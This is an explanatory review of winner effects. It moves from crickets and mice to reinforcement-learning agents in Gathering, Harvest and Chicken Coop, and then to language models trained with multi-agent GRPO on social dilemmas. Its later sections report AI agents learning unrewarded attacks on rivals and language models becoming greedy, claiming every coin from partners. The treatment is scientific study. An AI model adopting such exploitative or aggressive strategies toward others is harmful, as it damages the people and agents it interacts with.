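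Crickets became more persistent after unopposed wins, but also after fights that neither cricket won, which is harder to reconcile with learning from wins. Rillich and Stevenson gave some crickets two victories over opponents that had already lost a fight and retreated without resisting. When these winners then fought each other, their fights typically lasted 10 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for inexperienced crickets. Other crickets fought twice, but the researchers separated them after 4 seconds, before either had won. Their next fights typically lasted 11 seconds.

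A reinforcement account could explain the easy victories as rewards for threatening a rival. It could explain the interrupted fights only if fighting itself were rewarding, and then winning would be unnecessary. A simpler explanation is that all these experiences arouse the cricket. Octopamine in a cricket's blood rises almost fivefold after a fight, whether it wins or loses, and flying also makes crickets more aggressive through octopamine. Levels in the blood may not match those in the brain, but an animal can't learn which of its actions to repeat from a signal that is the same after a victory and a defeat.

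The cricket's loser effect lasts for hours, but it also behaves more like a state than a stored value. Rieger and colleagues describe experiments in which defeated crickets became willing to fight again after they had flown. Tumbling them in a tube did not have this effect. Flying gives a cricket no information about whether fighting is worthwhile, so it should not change a value the cricket has learned from fighting.

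Temporary states can also hide or exaggerate learning. If fighting satisfies an animal for a while, as eating does, the animal could seem less aggressive soon after a win than it has learned to be. If winning leaves the animal excited, an early test could make the learning look stronger than it is. Testing different animals at several intervals after the same rigged win would help separate learning from these temporary effects.

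### Effects that last for days

Rillich and Stevenson report that winner effects in rodents can last two to six days, which is too long for simple arousal to explain. Lin's group has looked for a lasting change in the ventromedial hypothalamus, a region that drives attack. Falkner and Lin (2014), in *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression*, report that stimulating this region can make rodents attack animals they would normally leave alone, and even an inflated rubber glove.

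In NYU's *Artificial Triggering of the Plasticity Cascade in VMHvl Cells Enhances Aggression*, researchers gave male mice that lived alone experience of winning by putting a non-aggressive male into their home cages for ten minutes at a time. The Transmitter's *Synaptic changes shape winning mice into bullies* reports that after 1, 5 or 10 days of this, mice with more wins attacked sooner and for longer. After ten days of wins, mice attacked strangers faster than they attacked familiar opponents, and they were still highly aggressive after a week alone. Mice with fewer wins lost their extra aggression in that time.

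Changes in the hypothalamus followed a similar course. After five days of winning, its cells had grown more of the small spines that receive signals from other cells, and it received stronger input from part of the amygdala, another region involved in aggression. By the tenth day the number of spines had returned to normal, but more of them had a large, mushroom-like shape that may make connections more stable. The effects of winning were therefore temporary after a short run of wins but lasting after a longer one, so a passing aggressive state can be an early stage in forming a lasting tendency toward aggression.

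This change resembles the general weight in Leimar's models because it affected behaviour towards every opponent, but it may not require a reward. When the researchers activated the hypothalamus and its amygdala input together, the connection grew stronger and the mice became more aggressive. Many connections between brain cells strengthen when the cells are active at the same time, whatever happens next. The mice may have become more aggressive because they had practised attacking, not because the attacks had succeeded. To tell these explanations apart, Lin's group would need mice that fought just as often without winning. The intruders were also docile, so it is uncertain whether the extra aggression would help against an opponent that fought back.

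### Where the win happens, and what hormones do

California mice provide better evidence about winning itself. In the experiments that Rieger and colleagues review, males of this territorial species won three fights before the test, and they showed a winner effect after winning at home but not after winning away. A simple rule that reinforces attacking after every win would predict the effect wherever the fights took place.

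Part of the difference seems to be hormonal. A male's testosterone rises briefly about 45 minutes after a home win, but not after an away win. To test whether this rise matters, researchers castrated males and gave them implants that kept testosterone at its normal baseline. When these mice won and received only an injection of salt water, they were no more aggressive in later fights. The rise in testosterone therefore appears to be necessary for a win to increase later aggression in this species.

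A hormone that peaks 45 minutes after a fight comes too late to reinforce the specific bite or threat that worked, since any eligibility trace that lasts for seconds would have vanished. It could still help consolidate what the mouse learned during the fight, or make the victory more rewarding in retrospect. Hamsters will dose themselves with testosterone-like steroids, and animals come to prefer places where they have received testosterone. Winning at home also increases the number of testosterone receptors in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral tegmental area, while winning away from home does not. Rieger and colleagues speculate that this increase makes future fights more rewarding. Such an effect would work alongside prediction-error learning by changing the size of the reward.

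Testosterone doesn't seem to play this role in every case. When Lin's group strengthened the attack circuit in laboratory mice, the mice became more aggressive without a rise in testosterone. Perhaps the hormone normally helps start the changes that the researchers produced directly, or perhaps the two species differ.

White-footed mice are closely related to California mice but don't defend territories. They normally show neither a rise in testosterone after winning nor a winner effect, but they developed a winner effect when researchers injected them with testosterone after their victories. Winning can evidently make these mice more likely to win again, but it doesn't normally do so on its own.

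## Does scarcity teach reinforcement learning agents to attack?

Researchers can give artificial agents no direct reward or penalty for attacking and see whether they learn to attack anyway. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind did this in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), using a game called Gathering. Two agents move around a grid and collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. An apple reappears a fixed time after an agent takes it. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Neither agent gains or loses reward from this, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition.

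The researchers varied how long apples took to reappear and how long a tagged agent stayed out. Each pair of agents trained for 40 million steps, or 40,000 games of 1,000 steps. The researchers measured aggression as the number of shots divided by the time both agents were in the game. Agents fired more when apples were scarcer or tagged agents stayed out longer.

Leibo and colleagues took aggressive policies from the harsher environments and peaceful ones from the milder environments, and matched them against each other to find out what agents gained by attacking. In many settings the game was a sequential social dilemma, in which each agent gains by exploiting the other but both do better if both cooperate. Most of these were versions of the prisoner's dilemma, so the aggressive policy earned more reward whatever the rival did, although two peaceful agents earned more than two aggressive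 ones. An agent that attacks a peaceful rival gets the apples to itself. Against an aggressive rival, a peaceful agent never gets time alone with the apples, but an aggressive agent gets some because the two take turns removing each other.

### How an unrewarded shot gains value

The agents were deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the value of every action in the current situation. They have no separate actor. They usually take the action with the highest estimated value, and sometimes a random one. After each step, the agent computes a reward prediction error and moves its estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the new figure:

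```
error = reward
        + discount factor × (value of the best next action)
        − (value of the action taken)
```

An agent that happens to be alone collects more apples, so it learns to value being alone. Bootstrapping then passes this value back to the hit that removes the rival, and later to whatever tends to come before the hit, such as turning to face the rival.

Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor. An extra apple ten steps later is worth 0.90 if the discount factor is 0.99, the default in these experiments, but only 0.35 if it is 0.9. The table shows what the extra apples from an attack are worth at the moment of the shot, assuming the rival's absence brings one every ten steps.

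| Rival's absence | Value of the extra apples, discount factor 0.99 | Value of the extra apples, discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 20 steps | 1.72 | 0.47 |
| 50 steps | 3.74 | 0.53 |
| 100 steps | 6.00 | 0.54 |

If aiming makes the agent miss one apple that it could have eaten immediately, the patient agent gains from an attack that removes the rival for 20 steps or more, but the impatient agent never does, however long the rival stays away. In the experiments, agents that gave more weight to later rewards also attacked more readily.

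Scarcity matters because it determines whether an agent gets more apples when its rival is gone. When apples reappear faster than one agent can collect them, an agent collects no more alone than with a rival present. Leibo and colleagues found that even patient agents did not learn to attack when apples were that abundant. Since the beam worked the same way in every environment, this is good evidence that the agents attacked to get more apples.

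### Why larger networks attacked more

The same researchers built a second game, Wolfpack, in which two agents play wolves that chase a prey. When either wolf catches it, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are within that distance. Hunting alone is the uncooperative choice. The table shows how three changes to the agents affected behaviour in the two games.

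| Change | Tagging in Gathering | Hunting alone in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Later rewards count for more | More | More |
| Larger store of past experience | Less | Less |
| Larger neural network | More | Less |

The agents learned from a constantly refreshed store of recent steps, which held either 100,000 steps (about 100 games) or ten times as many. Agents with the larger store tagged less. Leibo and colleagues suggest this is because extra experience of the rival improves an agent's dodging more than its aim. Another possibility is that a larger store contains more old games, which makes an agent slower to respond to what its rival does now.

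Network size is the only change that had opposite effects in the two games. An agent can collect apples while paying little attention to its rival, but hitting a moving target requires attention, and an agent with a small network may be unable to learn it well. In Wolfpack, cooperation is the harder skill, because the wolves have to find or wait for each other before the catch. Agents with larger networks therefore seem to have learned more of the harder profitable behaviour in each game. DeepMind's own summary, *Understanding Agent Cooperation* by Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), reports that agents with larger networks tagged more at every level of scarcity.

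This explanation fits both games, but the researchers came to it after seeing the results. They could test it by making the beam wider, which should let small networks attack nearly as often as large ones. If the explanation is right, a more capable learner will be better at learning to attack when attacking is difficult and increases its reward, but it won't necessarily be more or less aggressive in general.

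### Attack over a shared resource

Apples always grow back in Gathering, but *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) studied a game in which agents can destroy the supply by taking too many. An empty spot with more than four apples nearby takes ten steps on average to grow a new one. With only one or two apples nearby it takes 100 steps, and with none it stays empty until the next game. One hit from a beam removes an agent for 25 steps, again without any direct reward or penalty.

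For about the first 900 games, apples were plentiful. The agents found no benefit in tagging and quickly learned not to do it. But they were getting better at harvesting, and soon they were clearing the map of apples about halfway through each game. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start, when they moved at random. They began to tag one another only then, first when apples were very scarce and later when there were more.

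The same agents went from peaceful to attacking as apples ran out, which suggests that they learned to tag because of scarcity. They had also had more practice by then, so the timing alone can't show whether scarcity or greater skill caused the change.

Harvests were larger when agents tagged each other more. Tagged agents could not eat, which gave the apples time to regrow, and the group's total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably. More aggression, measured by tags, can therefore accompany a gain for the group, at least compared with agents that harvest without restraint.

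The agents kept tagging after the apples recovered, and Perolat and colleagues have evidence that tagging still benefited each agent individually rather than being a habit it no longer needed. After 3,000 games, an agent with a tagging policy received more reward than one without, regardless of how many of the others refrained from tagging. The group as a whole would have received the most reward if seven of its members had refrained.

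In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could tag. It learned to keep the others out of a small territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more apples than they did. When every agent could tag and the map had walled regions with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to exclude the others took most of the rewards for a long time. Its lead eventually faded on one such map but persisted on another, where one region was richer than the rest. Learning first brought no lasting advantage on maps where regions had several entrances or no walls.

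Agents can also do harm under scarcity without attacking anyone. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied AI agents that independently decided when to use a resource of limited capacity. They had no way to attack each other and could only demand too much of the resource. When capacity was scarce, reinforcement learning made them overload it more often, as did mixing different AI models. Letting the agents form groups reduced the problem. In *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), every team of language models also eventually exhausted a shared orchard.

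### Does learning only push aggression upwards?

Leibo and colleagues remark that when learning changed how often agents in Gathering fired the beam, they almost always fired it more. The learning rule treats firing like any other action, and the agents that Perolat studied began by learning not to tag, so this increase doesn't show that reinforcement learning is biased towards attack.

The agents' random starting behavior may explain the difference. An agent that chooses randomly among eight actions will fire on about 12.5% of steps. If firing is useless, learning has to lower this rate. By the end of training, the agents in both studies took a random action on 10% of steps, so even one that had learned to avoid the beam would fire on about 1.25% of steps. Whether beam use seems to rise or fall therefore depends on whether the count includes the early, mostly random games.

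The remark also concerns a minority of cases. Leibo and colleagues report that the differences between environments appeared early in training and mostly persisted. Where beam use did rise later, the agents may have become better at aiming, which makes each shot more rewarding. They may also have been responding to each other, since a peaceful agent does badly against an aggressive one. Either explanation would account for the increase without a bias in the learning rule.

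### Learned attack without a winner effect

These agents show a fairly pure form of success-reinforced aggression. Attacks brought no direct reward, but the agents learned to attack where doing so led to more apples. Nobody has shown that this learning produces a winner effect.

Neither study assigned wins at random. The two agents in a Gathering match learned together throughout training, and an agent that hit its rival more often may simply have been the better learner. The same may be true of the agents that were first to claim a territory in the shared-resource game, because the researchers did not choose which agents would learn first.

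The matches between aggressive and peaceful policies come closest to testing agents against new opponents. The two kinds of policy came from different environments, so they could not have trained together, and the aggressive ones usually earned more. But they differed in everything they had experienced during training, including how scarce the apples were. The matches therefore show that learned aggression can work against an unfamiliar opponent, but they don't show that winning made an agent better at aggression.

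An agent trained in Gathering would probably apply what it had learned to any new rival, because every rival appeared as the same red square and the agent could not keep a separate policy for each one. In Leimar's terms, its generalisation factor was in effect 1. It might still lose to a new rival, because a policy for hitting one rival may fail against another that moves differently.

DeepMind later introduced a standard set of tests, Melting Pot, in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021). It puts trained agents into more than 80 situations with partners or rivals they have never met, and does not let them learn during the test. A researcher could run a forced-win test by giving wins to randomly chosen copies of an agent, then using Melting Pot for the second half.

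### Changing the reward

If agents attack because it brings them more apples, the obvious remedy is to change what they find rewarding. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave groups of five agents a dislike of unequal rewards:

```
felt reward = own reward
              − a × (how far others are ahead, on average)
              − b × (how far others are behind, on average)
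```

The comparison uses a running total of recent rewards that gradually fades. The researchers liken the first penalty to envy and the second to guilt, and got their strongest results with a = 5 and b = 0.05. At those values, an agent one apple behind each of the other four loses 5 points on every step while the gap lasts, and an agent one apple ahead of them all loses 0.05.

They tested this in Harvest, which resembles the shared-resource game above, and in Cleanup, where apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to remove waste from the water supply. In both games, a hit from the beam subtracted 1 from the attacker's reward and 50 from the target's, instead of removing the target.

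In Harvest, a single envious agent was enough to make harvesting more sustainable. It did this by fining agents that took too much, and the group lost huge amounts of reward to fines. Fining was easy to learn because, under the envy formula, a hit takes 50 from the recent total of an agent that is ahead. This immediately removes the envy that agent caused, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for extra apples. When the researchers delayed the envy penalty, the benefit disappeared.

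Guilt worked better in Cleanup. With five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned the water and the group earned a large total without heavy losses to fines. But most of the group had to feel guilt for this to work, because selfish agents could exploit those that did. Hughes and colleagues show that a dislike of inequality can reduce overharvesting and free riding, but not that it makes agents less likely to attack, and in Harvest envy made attacks more likely.

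A more direct approach is to reward an agent for its rival's apples too. If they count as much as its own, the agent gains nothing by taking one, and it still loses the time spent aiming. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) combined this kind of altruism with a preference for equal rewards. In Cleanup and Harvest, agents with both preferences earned more in total than selfish or inequity-averse agents, and shared the rewards more evenly.

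The benchmark suite *SocialJax* (2025) still compares such rewards, testing agents trained on their own reward, a common reward or a weighted mixture across a range of social dilemmas. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) still uses Gathering, but has language models write the players' policies as programs. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) attributes the cooperation it found among such programs to optimising all the players together, and says that individually rational players would have no reason to keep cooperating.

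Rewarding agents for the group's total would not necessarily stop them from attacking. In the game that Perolat studied, the group did best when some members kept tagging, so agents trained on a shared reward might still learn to remove one another. They may also cope badly with unfamiliar partners. In Leibo and colleagues' Melting Pot tests, agents trained on collective reward were often less robust with such partners than agents trained on individual reward.

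### Making unprovoked attacks costly

In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) made agents more peaceful by adding reputation to the reward. Ten deep Q-networks played Harvest with a beam that temporarily removes its target. Each agent rated the others it could see, using fixed rules that the researchers wrote. It lowered its rating of an agent that took one of the last two apples in view or fired at a third agent with a good reputation. Firing at an agent with a bad reputation did not change the attacker's reputation. Agents could also share their ratings with those nearby or with everyone.

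At every step, each agent received its own reputation, a number between −1 and 1, in addition to any apples. Without reputation, the average return peaked at 67 apples and then fell to about 50 as the agents stripped the map. With reputation, the average return rose above 110, and there were fewer removals.

Since a perfect reputation was worth an apple on every step, an unprovoked attack could lose an agent far more reward than it gained. The experiment shows that agents will learn to be peaceful when the reward for it is large enough and someone has specified what counts as an offence, but not that they would develop such rules themselves.

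The agents also kept using the beam, but aimed it more often at those with bad reputations. They did this most accurately when everyone shared opinions, and the group then collected the most apples. But the rewards were also less equal, and there was slightly less peace than when opinions stayed local or private. Wu and Silva suggest that the whole population targeted an agent with a bad reputation, leaving it little chance to recover. If so, one early offence could keep an agent losing for a long time without changing how it fights.

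### Changing how agents learn about each other

Some recent methods do not change the reward. *In Trust We Survive* (2026) describes agents that learn how far to trust their surroundings while earning reward only for what they harvest themselves. Over 30 runs, they competed for the same resource less often than comparable agents without trust. This result is closer to learning to avoid a crowded spot than to learning not to attack.

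Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents to play the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds at a time, half the time against another learner and half the time against a simple strategy drawn at random. The agents had to work out from their opponent's moves which kind they faced, and they learned to cooperate. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up defecting, and so did agents that knew from the start who their opponent was.

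Mutual extortion explains this result. An agent that adapts to its opponent during a game can be extorted, because the opponent can behave in ways that make cooperating on unequal terms the agent's best reply. When the researchers trained a second agent against an adaptable one, the second agent learned to extort it. But when two extorting agents played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthened this change.

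Defecting in this game only lowers the other player's score, so the experiment did not measure attacks like those in Gathering. But the aggression in Gathering may have depended partly on training each agent against a single rival, since Weis's agents defected under that condition, among others. Training against more varied rivals might not have reduced the aggression on its own, because the standard Gathering agents reacted only to what was in view. Without memory of earlier moves, they could not have worked out what kind of rival they were facing.

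## Can a lucky early win make an artificial agent dominant?

Agents in Gathering could not tell their rivals apart, but in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) studied agents that see only their opponent's identity. Their game, Chicken Coop, sorts six agents into random pairs, and each pair plays one round of Chicken. Both players choose at the same time whether to attack or yield, and the table shows the resulting rewards.

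| | Rival yields | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent attacks | 5 | −10 |
| Agent yields | 0 | −2 |

No agent could be stronger than another, because the game does not model fighting ability. All six learned with proximal policy optimisation, a standard actor-critic algorithm that limits how far a policy can move in one update. Each agent had its own neural network and updated it every 512 rounds, so any two agents met about 100 times between updates.

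Rachum and colleagues trained 300 separate populations. They counted one agent as dominant over another if its attack rate was more than 55 percentage points higher when the two met. The populations settled into 248 distinct hierarchies, and the most common ones appeared only three times each. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A.

The ranks look like the result of chance. Six agents can form 720 rankings without a cycle. If each cyclic hierarchy appeared in only one population, the other 283 populations had rankings without a cycle. Drawing 283 rankings at random from the 720 would give about 234 different ones, close to the actual number, 231.

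### How a small lead grows

Whether attacking pays depends on how often the rival attacks. If it attacks with probability q, the average rewards are

```
attacking:  5 × (1 − q) − 10 × q = 5 − 15q
yielding:   0 × (1 − q) −  2 × q = −2q
```

Attacking earns more on average than yielding when q, the probability that the rival attacks, is below 5/13, or about 38%. If the rival attacks half the time, attacking earns an average of −2.5 and yielding earns −1. If it attacks 30% of the time, attacking earns 0.5 and yielding earns −0.6.

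Two agents that start near 50% therefore both learn to attack less. The one whose attack rate falls faster reaches 38% first, and from then on its rival does better by attacking. As the rival attacks more, the advantage of yielding over attacking grows for the first agent.

The table follows two agents that start at 52% and 48%. It uses the average update for an actor-critic learner, with a learning rate of 0.5.

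| Updates | Agent A attacks | Agent B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 48% |
| 4 | 47% | 33% |
| 8 | 63% | 20% |
| 12 | 85% | 8% |
| 16 | 93% | 4% |

A becomes dominant mainly by being slower to give up than B. Both become less aggressive in the first few updates, and A starts to attack more only after B has dropped below the threshold.

Random variation in real learners' updates is enough to separate two agents that start out the same. Over 100 meetings, an agent with a true attack rate of 50% will typically attack between 45 and 55 times, and its rewards depend on which of the rival's moves those attacks happen to meet. If both agents started at exactly 50% and always received the average update, they would both fall to 38% and stay there.

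Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues (2011), in *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning*, mathematically analysed two learners in a hawk–dove game where the threshold is 50%. Both learners started with a 10% chance of playing hawk. Their chances rose towards 50%, and then sampling errors pushed them apart until one learner always played hawk and the other always played dove, with chance alone determining which became the hawk.

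Near the even mix, the gap between the two learners grows exponentially, so giving them more evidence before each update delays the split only a little. A batch of rounds 100 times as large makes the typical chance error ten times smaller, but the gap grows tenfold in a fixed time. In simulations, the time until the learners split did increase only with the logarithm of the batch size.

These learners had more information than those in Chicken Coop because they credited each action, whether or not they took it, with what it would have earned against the rival's actual moves. The equations also imply that forgetting can prevent the split. Forgetting shrinks the gap at a constant rate, and the learners stay evenly matched if it does so faster than learning widens the gap.

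### Who gets there first

In Chicken Coop, nobody traced the final ranks to particular early wins. The closest evidence comes from *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (Reddi and Vinnicombe, 2025), in which two deep Q-networks crossed a grid to reach opposite sides. Each agent received a reward for reaching its target, a large penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every step. The starting positions were symmetric, so the agents could have shared the task of avoiding each other, but one learned to walk straight across while the other learned to step aside or wait.

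The agent that went straight had found the reward first. It could then refine its route to cut the step penalty, while the other agent had to learn to cross a grid that already contained a fast, direct rival. This is consistent with an early lucky success leading to dominance. But Reddi and Vinnicombe didn't choose which agent succeeded first, so something else, such as better starting weights, could have caused both the early success and the straight path. They also didn't test either agent against a new partner.

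Once an agent in Chicken Coop is on top, its subordinates have little reason to challenge it. An agent loses 10 points if it attacks a rival that always attacks, but only 2 if it yields. Each extra subordinate raises an agent's average by 1.4 points per round, from −2 for the bottom agent to 5 for the top one. Still, five of the six agents do better than the −0.77 each would average if everyone attacked 38% of the time. In a hierarchy without exceptions, exactly one agent in each pair attacks, so the population is no more aggressive overall than if its agents chose at random.

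An early lead doesn't always last or produce dominance. In preliminary runs with higher learning rates, Rachum and colleagues saw agents settle firmly into one rank for a while, then move to another. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, found that memory can matter too. Their learners played Chicken with different payoffs, some maximising expected reward and others weighing losses more heavily, as people tend to. Most pairs split into an attacker and a yielder when learners couldn't see earlier rounds, but many kept mixing the two actions when they could see recent ones. In most of the settings with recent rounds visible, both players' average rewards settled near zero.

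Waldner and colleagues also included players that knew the payoffs from the start. These players had a large advantage over the learners, which had to adapt to them, but when two informed players met, both attacked forever.

Learners can also fail to split into hawks and doves because of how they use evidence. *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021) analyses players who respond to small samples of behaviour. It predicts that two populations will probably settle on the same mix of hawk and dove if the gain from attacking a player who yields is large. So whether small differences grow depends on the game, the learning rule and what the agents can observe.

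### Learning about one rival or about rivals in general

A dominance hierarchy could form without a winner effect. In Chicken Coop, an agent in the middle of a hierarchy attacks one rival at every meeting and yields to another at every meeting. It could learn to do this by learning about each rival separately, in which case a win over one rival would not change its behaviour towards the next.

Rachum and colleagues tested whether the agents needed to recognise each other. They replaced the opponent's identity with a random one in 0% to 100% of rounds, in steps of 10%, and trained ten populations at each level. The gap between the attack rates of the two agents in a pair shrank as agents became less able to identify their opponents reliably.

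Separate learning predicts that result, but the result doesn't rule out a general tendency to attack. Agents that can't recognise anyone could still divide into habitual attackers and habitual yielders. With these payoffs, the only stable division of six agents is two attackers and four yielders. An attacker then meets the other attacker one time in five and averages 2 points. A yielder averages −0.8 and would get −1 if it switched to attacking. Only 8 of the 15 pairs would contain one attacker and one yielder, so the average gap would be about half as large as in a full hierarchy. Overall attack rates would show whether this happened, but Rachum and colleagues report only the gap.

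The scarcity of cycles is better evidence that something carries over between rivals. *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies* gives the probability that a group of n animals has no cycle if every relationship falls either way at random:

```
n! / 2^(n(n−1)/2)
```

If a coin flip decided which agent in each pair was dominant, the chance that six agents would form a hierarchy with no cycle (such as A over B, B over C and C over A) would be 720/32,768, or 2.2%. In Chicken Coop, 231 of the 248 hierarchies, or 93%, had no cycle. An agent that dominated one rival must therefore have been more likely to dominate others.

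One explanation is that each agent uses a single network for all its rivals, so an update that makes it attack one of them can also make it readier to attack the rest. Models of animals show that this could be enough to produce a hierarchy. *Winner-loser effects improve social network efficiency between competitors* reports that equally strong competitors can form complex hierarchies at random when the results of contests affect later ones. van Haeringen and Hemelrijk (2022), in *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure*, consider winner and loser effects as a simple alternative to the theory that animals work out their ranks by reasoning or by watching others. In both cases the modellers wrote the effects into the rules, so the simulated animals did not learn them.

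The other explanation is that the agents were not quite identical. Neural networks normally start with random weights, so some agents may have begun slightly more inclined to attack everyone. That would also produce a clean ranking, even if early wins had no effect.

### What the newcomers learned

Another experiment by Rachum and colleagues helps separate these explanations, although they designed it to show that a hierarchy can outlive its members. They trained ten populations until each had a stable hierarchy, then replaced some of the agents with untrained ones and trained the newcomers. Each newcomer took the identity number of the agent it replaced.

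The veterans treated a newcomer according to its number. If the old agent number 4 had dominated them, they yielded to the new number 4, giving it a series of easy wins. If they had dominated the old number 2, they attacked the new one. A newcomer's early record therefore depended on its number rather than its starting weights, as if an experimenter had rigged its contests.

Rachum and colleagues then checked how the newcomers treated each other. With two veterans and four newcomers, a median of 80% of the relationships between newcomers matched the old hierarchy. If newcomers had learned about each rival separately, only about half should have matched, because the veterans' behaviour doesn't directly show how one newcomer should treat another. So what the newcomers learned from the veterans must have affected how they treated one another.

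The carry-over seems to have been strong, because the reported 80% match is about as high as it could be if the newcomers ranked themselves entirely by their results against the two veterans. Two newcomers would get different results only if at least one veteran ranked between them in the old hierarchy, which is true of half of all pairs. If those pairs all followed the old order and the others followed it half the time, 75% of relationships would match on average, and the median would be five out of six.

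This is probably the closest anyone has come to showing a winner effect in deep reinforcement learning agents, but it falls short of a forced-win test. The newcomers learned from the veterans and from each other at the same time, so they never met as strangers after the rigged contests ended. They had also all been through rigged contests, so the result could come from losers giving way, without winners becoming more aggressive.

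In Chicken Coop, therefore, success against some rivals seems to affect how agents treat others during training, although by the end they behave differently towards different rivals. In Leimar's terms, their generalisation factor is above 0 and below 1.

### A forced-win test for artificial agents

No published experiment, including any from 2025 or 2026, appears to have assigned wins at random to deep reinforcement learning agents and then tested them against new, matched opponents. Leimar and Bshary simulated staged contests between matched strangers, but the animals had earned their ranks. Recent work on hierarchies among artificial agents has mostly addressed other questions. For example, Mao and Tino (2026) found in *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* that small differences between simulated agents can grow into a stable hierarchy over generations. Their agents inherit an ability that can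 change through mutation at birth but not through experience, so they don't learn from winning. Large mutations mattered much more for a lasting hierarchy than the agents' initial differences.

The experiment would need few resources. Researchers would copy one untrained network several times, then have each copy play the same number of rounds against a different scripted opponent.

| Copy | Scripted opponent | Average reward for attacking | Average reward for yielding |
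|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | Always yields | 5 | 0 |
| Loser | Always attacks | −10 | −2 |
| Neutral | Attacks 5 times in 13 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

The neutral copy gets as much practice as the others, but on average it has no reason to attack more or less. Without it, the test could not separate a winner effect from a loser effect. The payoffs also need adjusting, because the winner scores 5 points more by attacking than by yielding, while the loser scores 8 points less. Without an adjustment, this difference would favour a larger loser effect regardless of the learning rule.

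A fourth copy could receive the same rewards as the winner, in the same order, whatever it chose to do, so its attacks would not have earned them. If, on average, the winner became more aggressive and this copy did not, the difference would have to come from the winner crediting its wins to its attacks.

Experiments should also vary the number of rigged wins. In Chicken Coop, an agent pools about 100 meetings with each rival before it updates, so one lucky win would hardly change it. Early luck would have to last over many rounds to matter.

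Each copy would then face a fresh copy of the original network, with no experience and equal ability. This test needs two versions, one with learning switched off and one with it on. With learning off, the result would show only the lasting effect of the rigged contests. If the agents keep learning, the same small lead could grow into complete dominance, as it did for the agents that started at 52% and 48%. Comparing the two versions would show how much of a winner's later success comes from the win itself and how much from the new rival learning to give way.

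Researchers would also need to vary whether the agents can tell opponents apart. In half the tests, the new opponent would carry an identity number that no agent had met before, and in the other half every opponent would look the same. If the winner effect appeared only when opponents looked the same, that would mean the agent had learned about its first rival and could not tell the new opponent from it. If the effect also appeared with a new number, the agent would be applying its experience to an opponent it could recognise as a stranger.

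Chicken has one serious weakness as a test, which is that attacking more often produces more wins by definition. Against an untrained opponent that attacks half the time, an agent with learning off that attacks in 60% of rounds will win 60% of the rounds in which exactly one player attacks. But its average reward will be −1.90, lower than the −1.75 it would get by attacking in 50% of rounds. The experiment should therefore record rewards as well as wins, and researchers should repeat it in a game like Gathering, where an attack can miss.

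Detecting a rise in the chance of winning from 50% to 55% would take about 1,600 decided contests in each group. The contests should come from many different starting networks, because contests with copies of a single network would show only how that network responds to winning.

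## Does training language models to win change how they treat others?

A success can affect a language model in two ways. If developers train the model on the result, they change its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to later prompts. If the result only appears in the model's prompt, the weights stay the same, and any effect ends when that text is removed. Only the first is reinforcement in the sense used so far.

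Language models also have earlier training, unlike the agents in Gathering, which started from scratch. They have learned to predict enormous amounts of human writing, and developers have usually trained them to be helpful. A model may therefore enter its first contest with a tendency to cooperate and detailed information about how people fight.

### Training on social dilemmas

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions relabelled A and B to make the models less likely to recognise it. In another, the players divided hats, books and balls that they valued differently.

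The third game, Trust-and-Split, lets the players talk before they divide ten coins. In each round, a coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other. The players' private rock-paper-scissors hands determine who gets which value, so they have to compare hands to find out. Each player then asks for a number of coins, and if the requests add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests.

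The pair does best if the player who values the coins more takes all ten, which gives each player an average of 50 points per round over time. If the other player also asks for ten, each gets five coins, so the greedy player gains 5 points and the rival loses 50. A learner that counts only its own reward will learn to make that request more often.

The training method, multi-agent GRPO, has the model play several games from the same starting conditions and compares each score with the average of the others. If four games score 20, 30, 30 and 40, the best score is 13.3 above the average of the other three, and the worst is 13.3 below. The method then makes the model's moves more likely if their game scored above that average and less likely if it scored below. The average serves as a baseline, much as a critic's estimate does.

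All the models became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their rewards started above the level of mutual defection and then drifted down to it. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for every coin.

Piche and colleagues also trained cooperative models by rewarding them for both players' points, then matched them against greedy ones. The table shows the average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

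| Pairing | Greedy model | Cooperative model |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy models | 27.5 each | – |
| Two cooperative models | – | 49.9 each |
| One of each | 50.6 | 17.5 |

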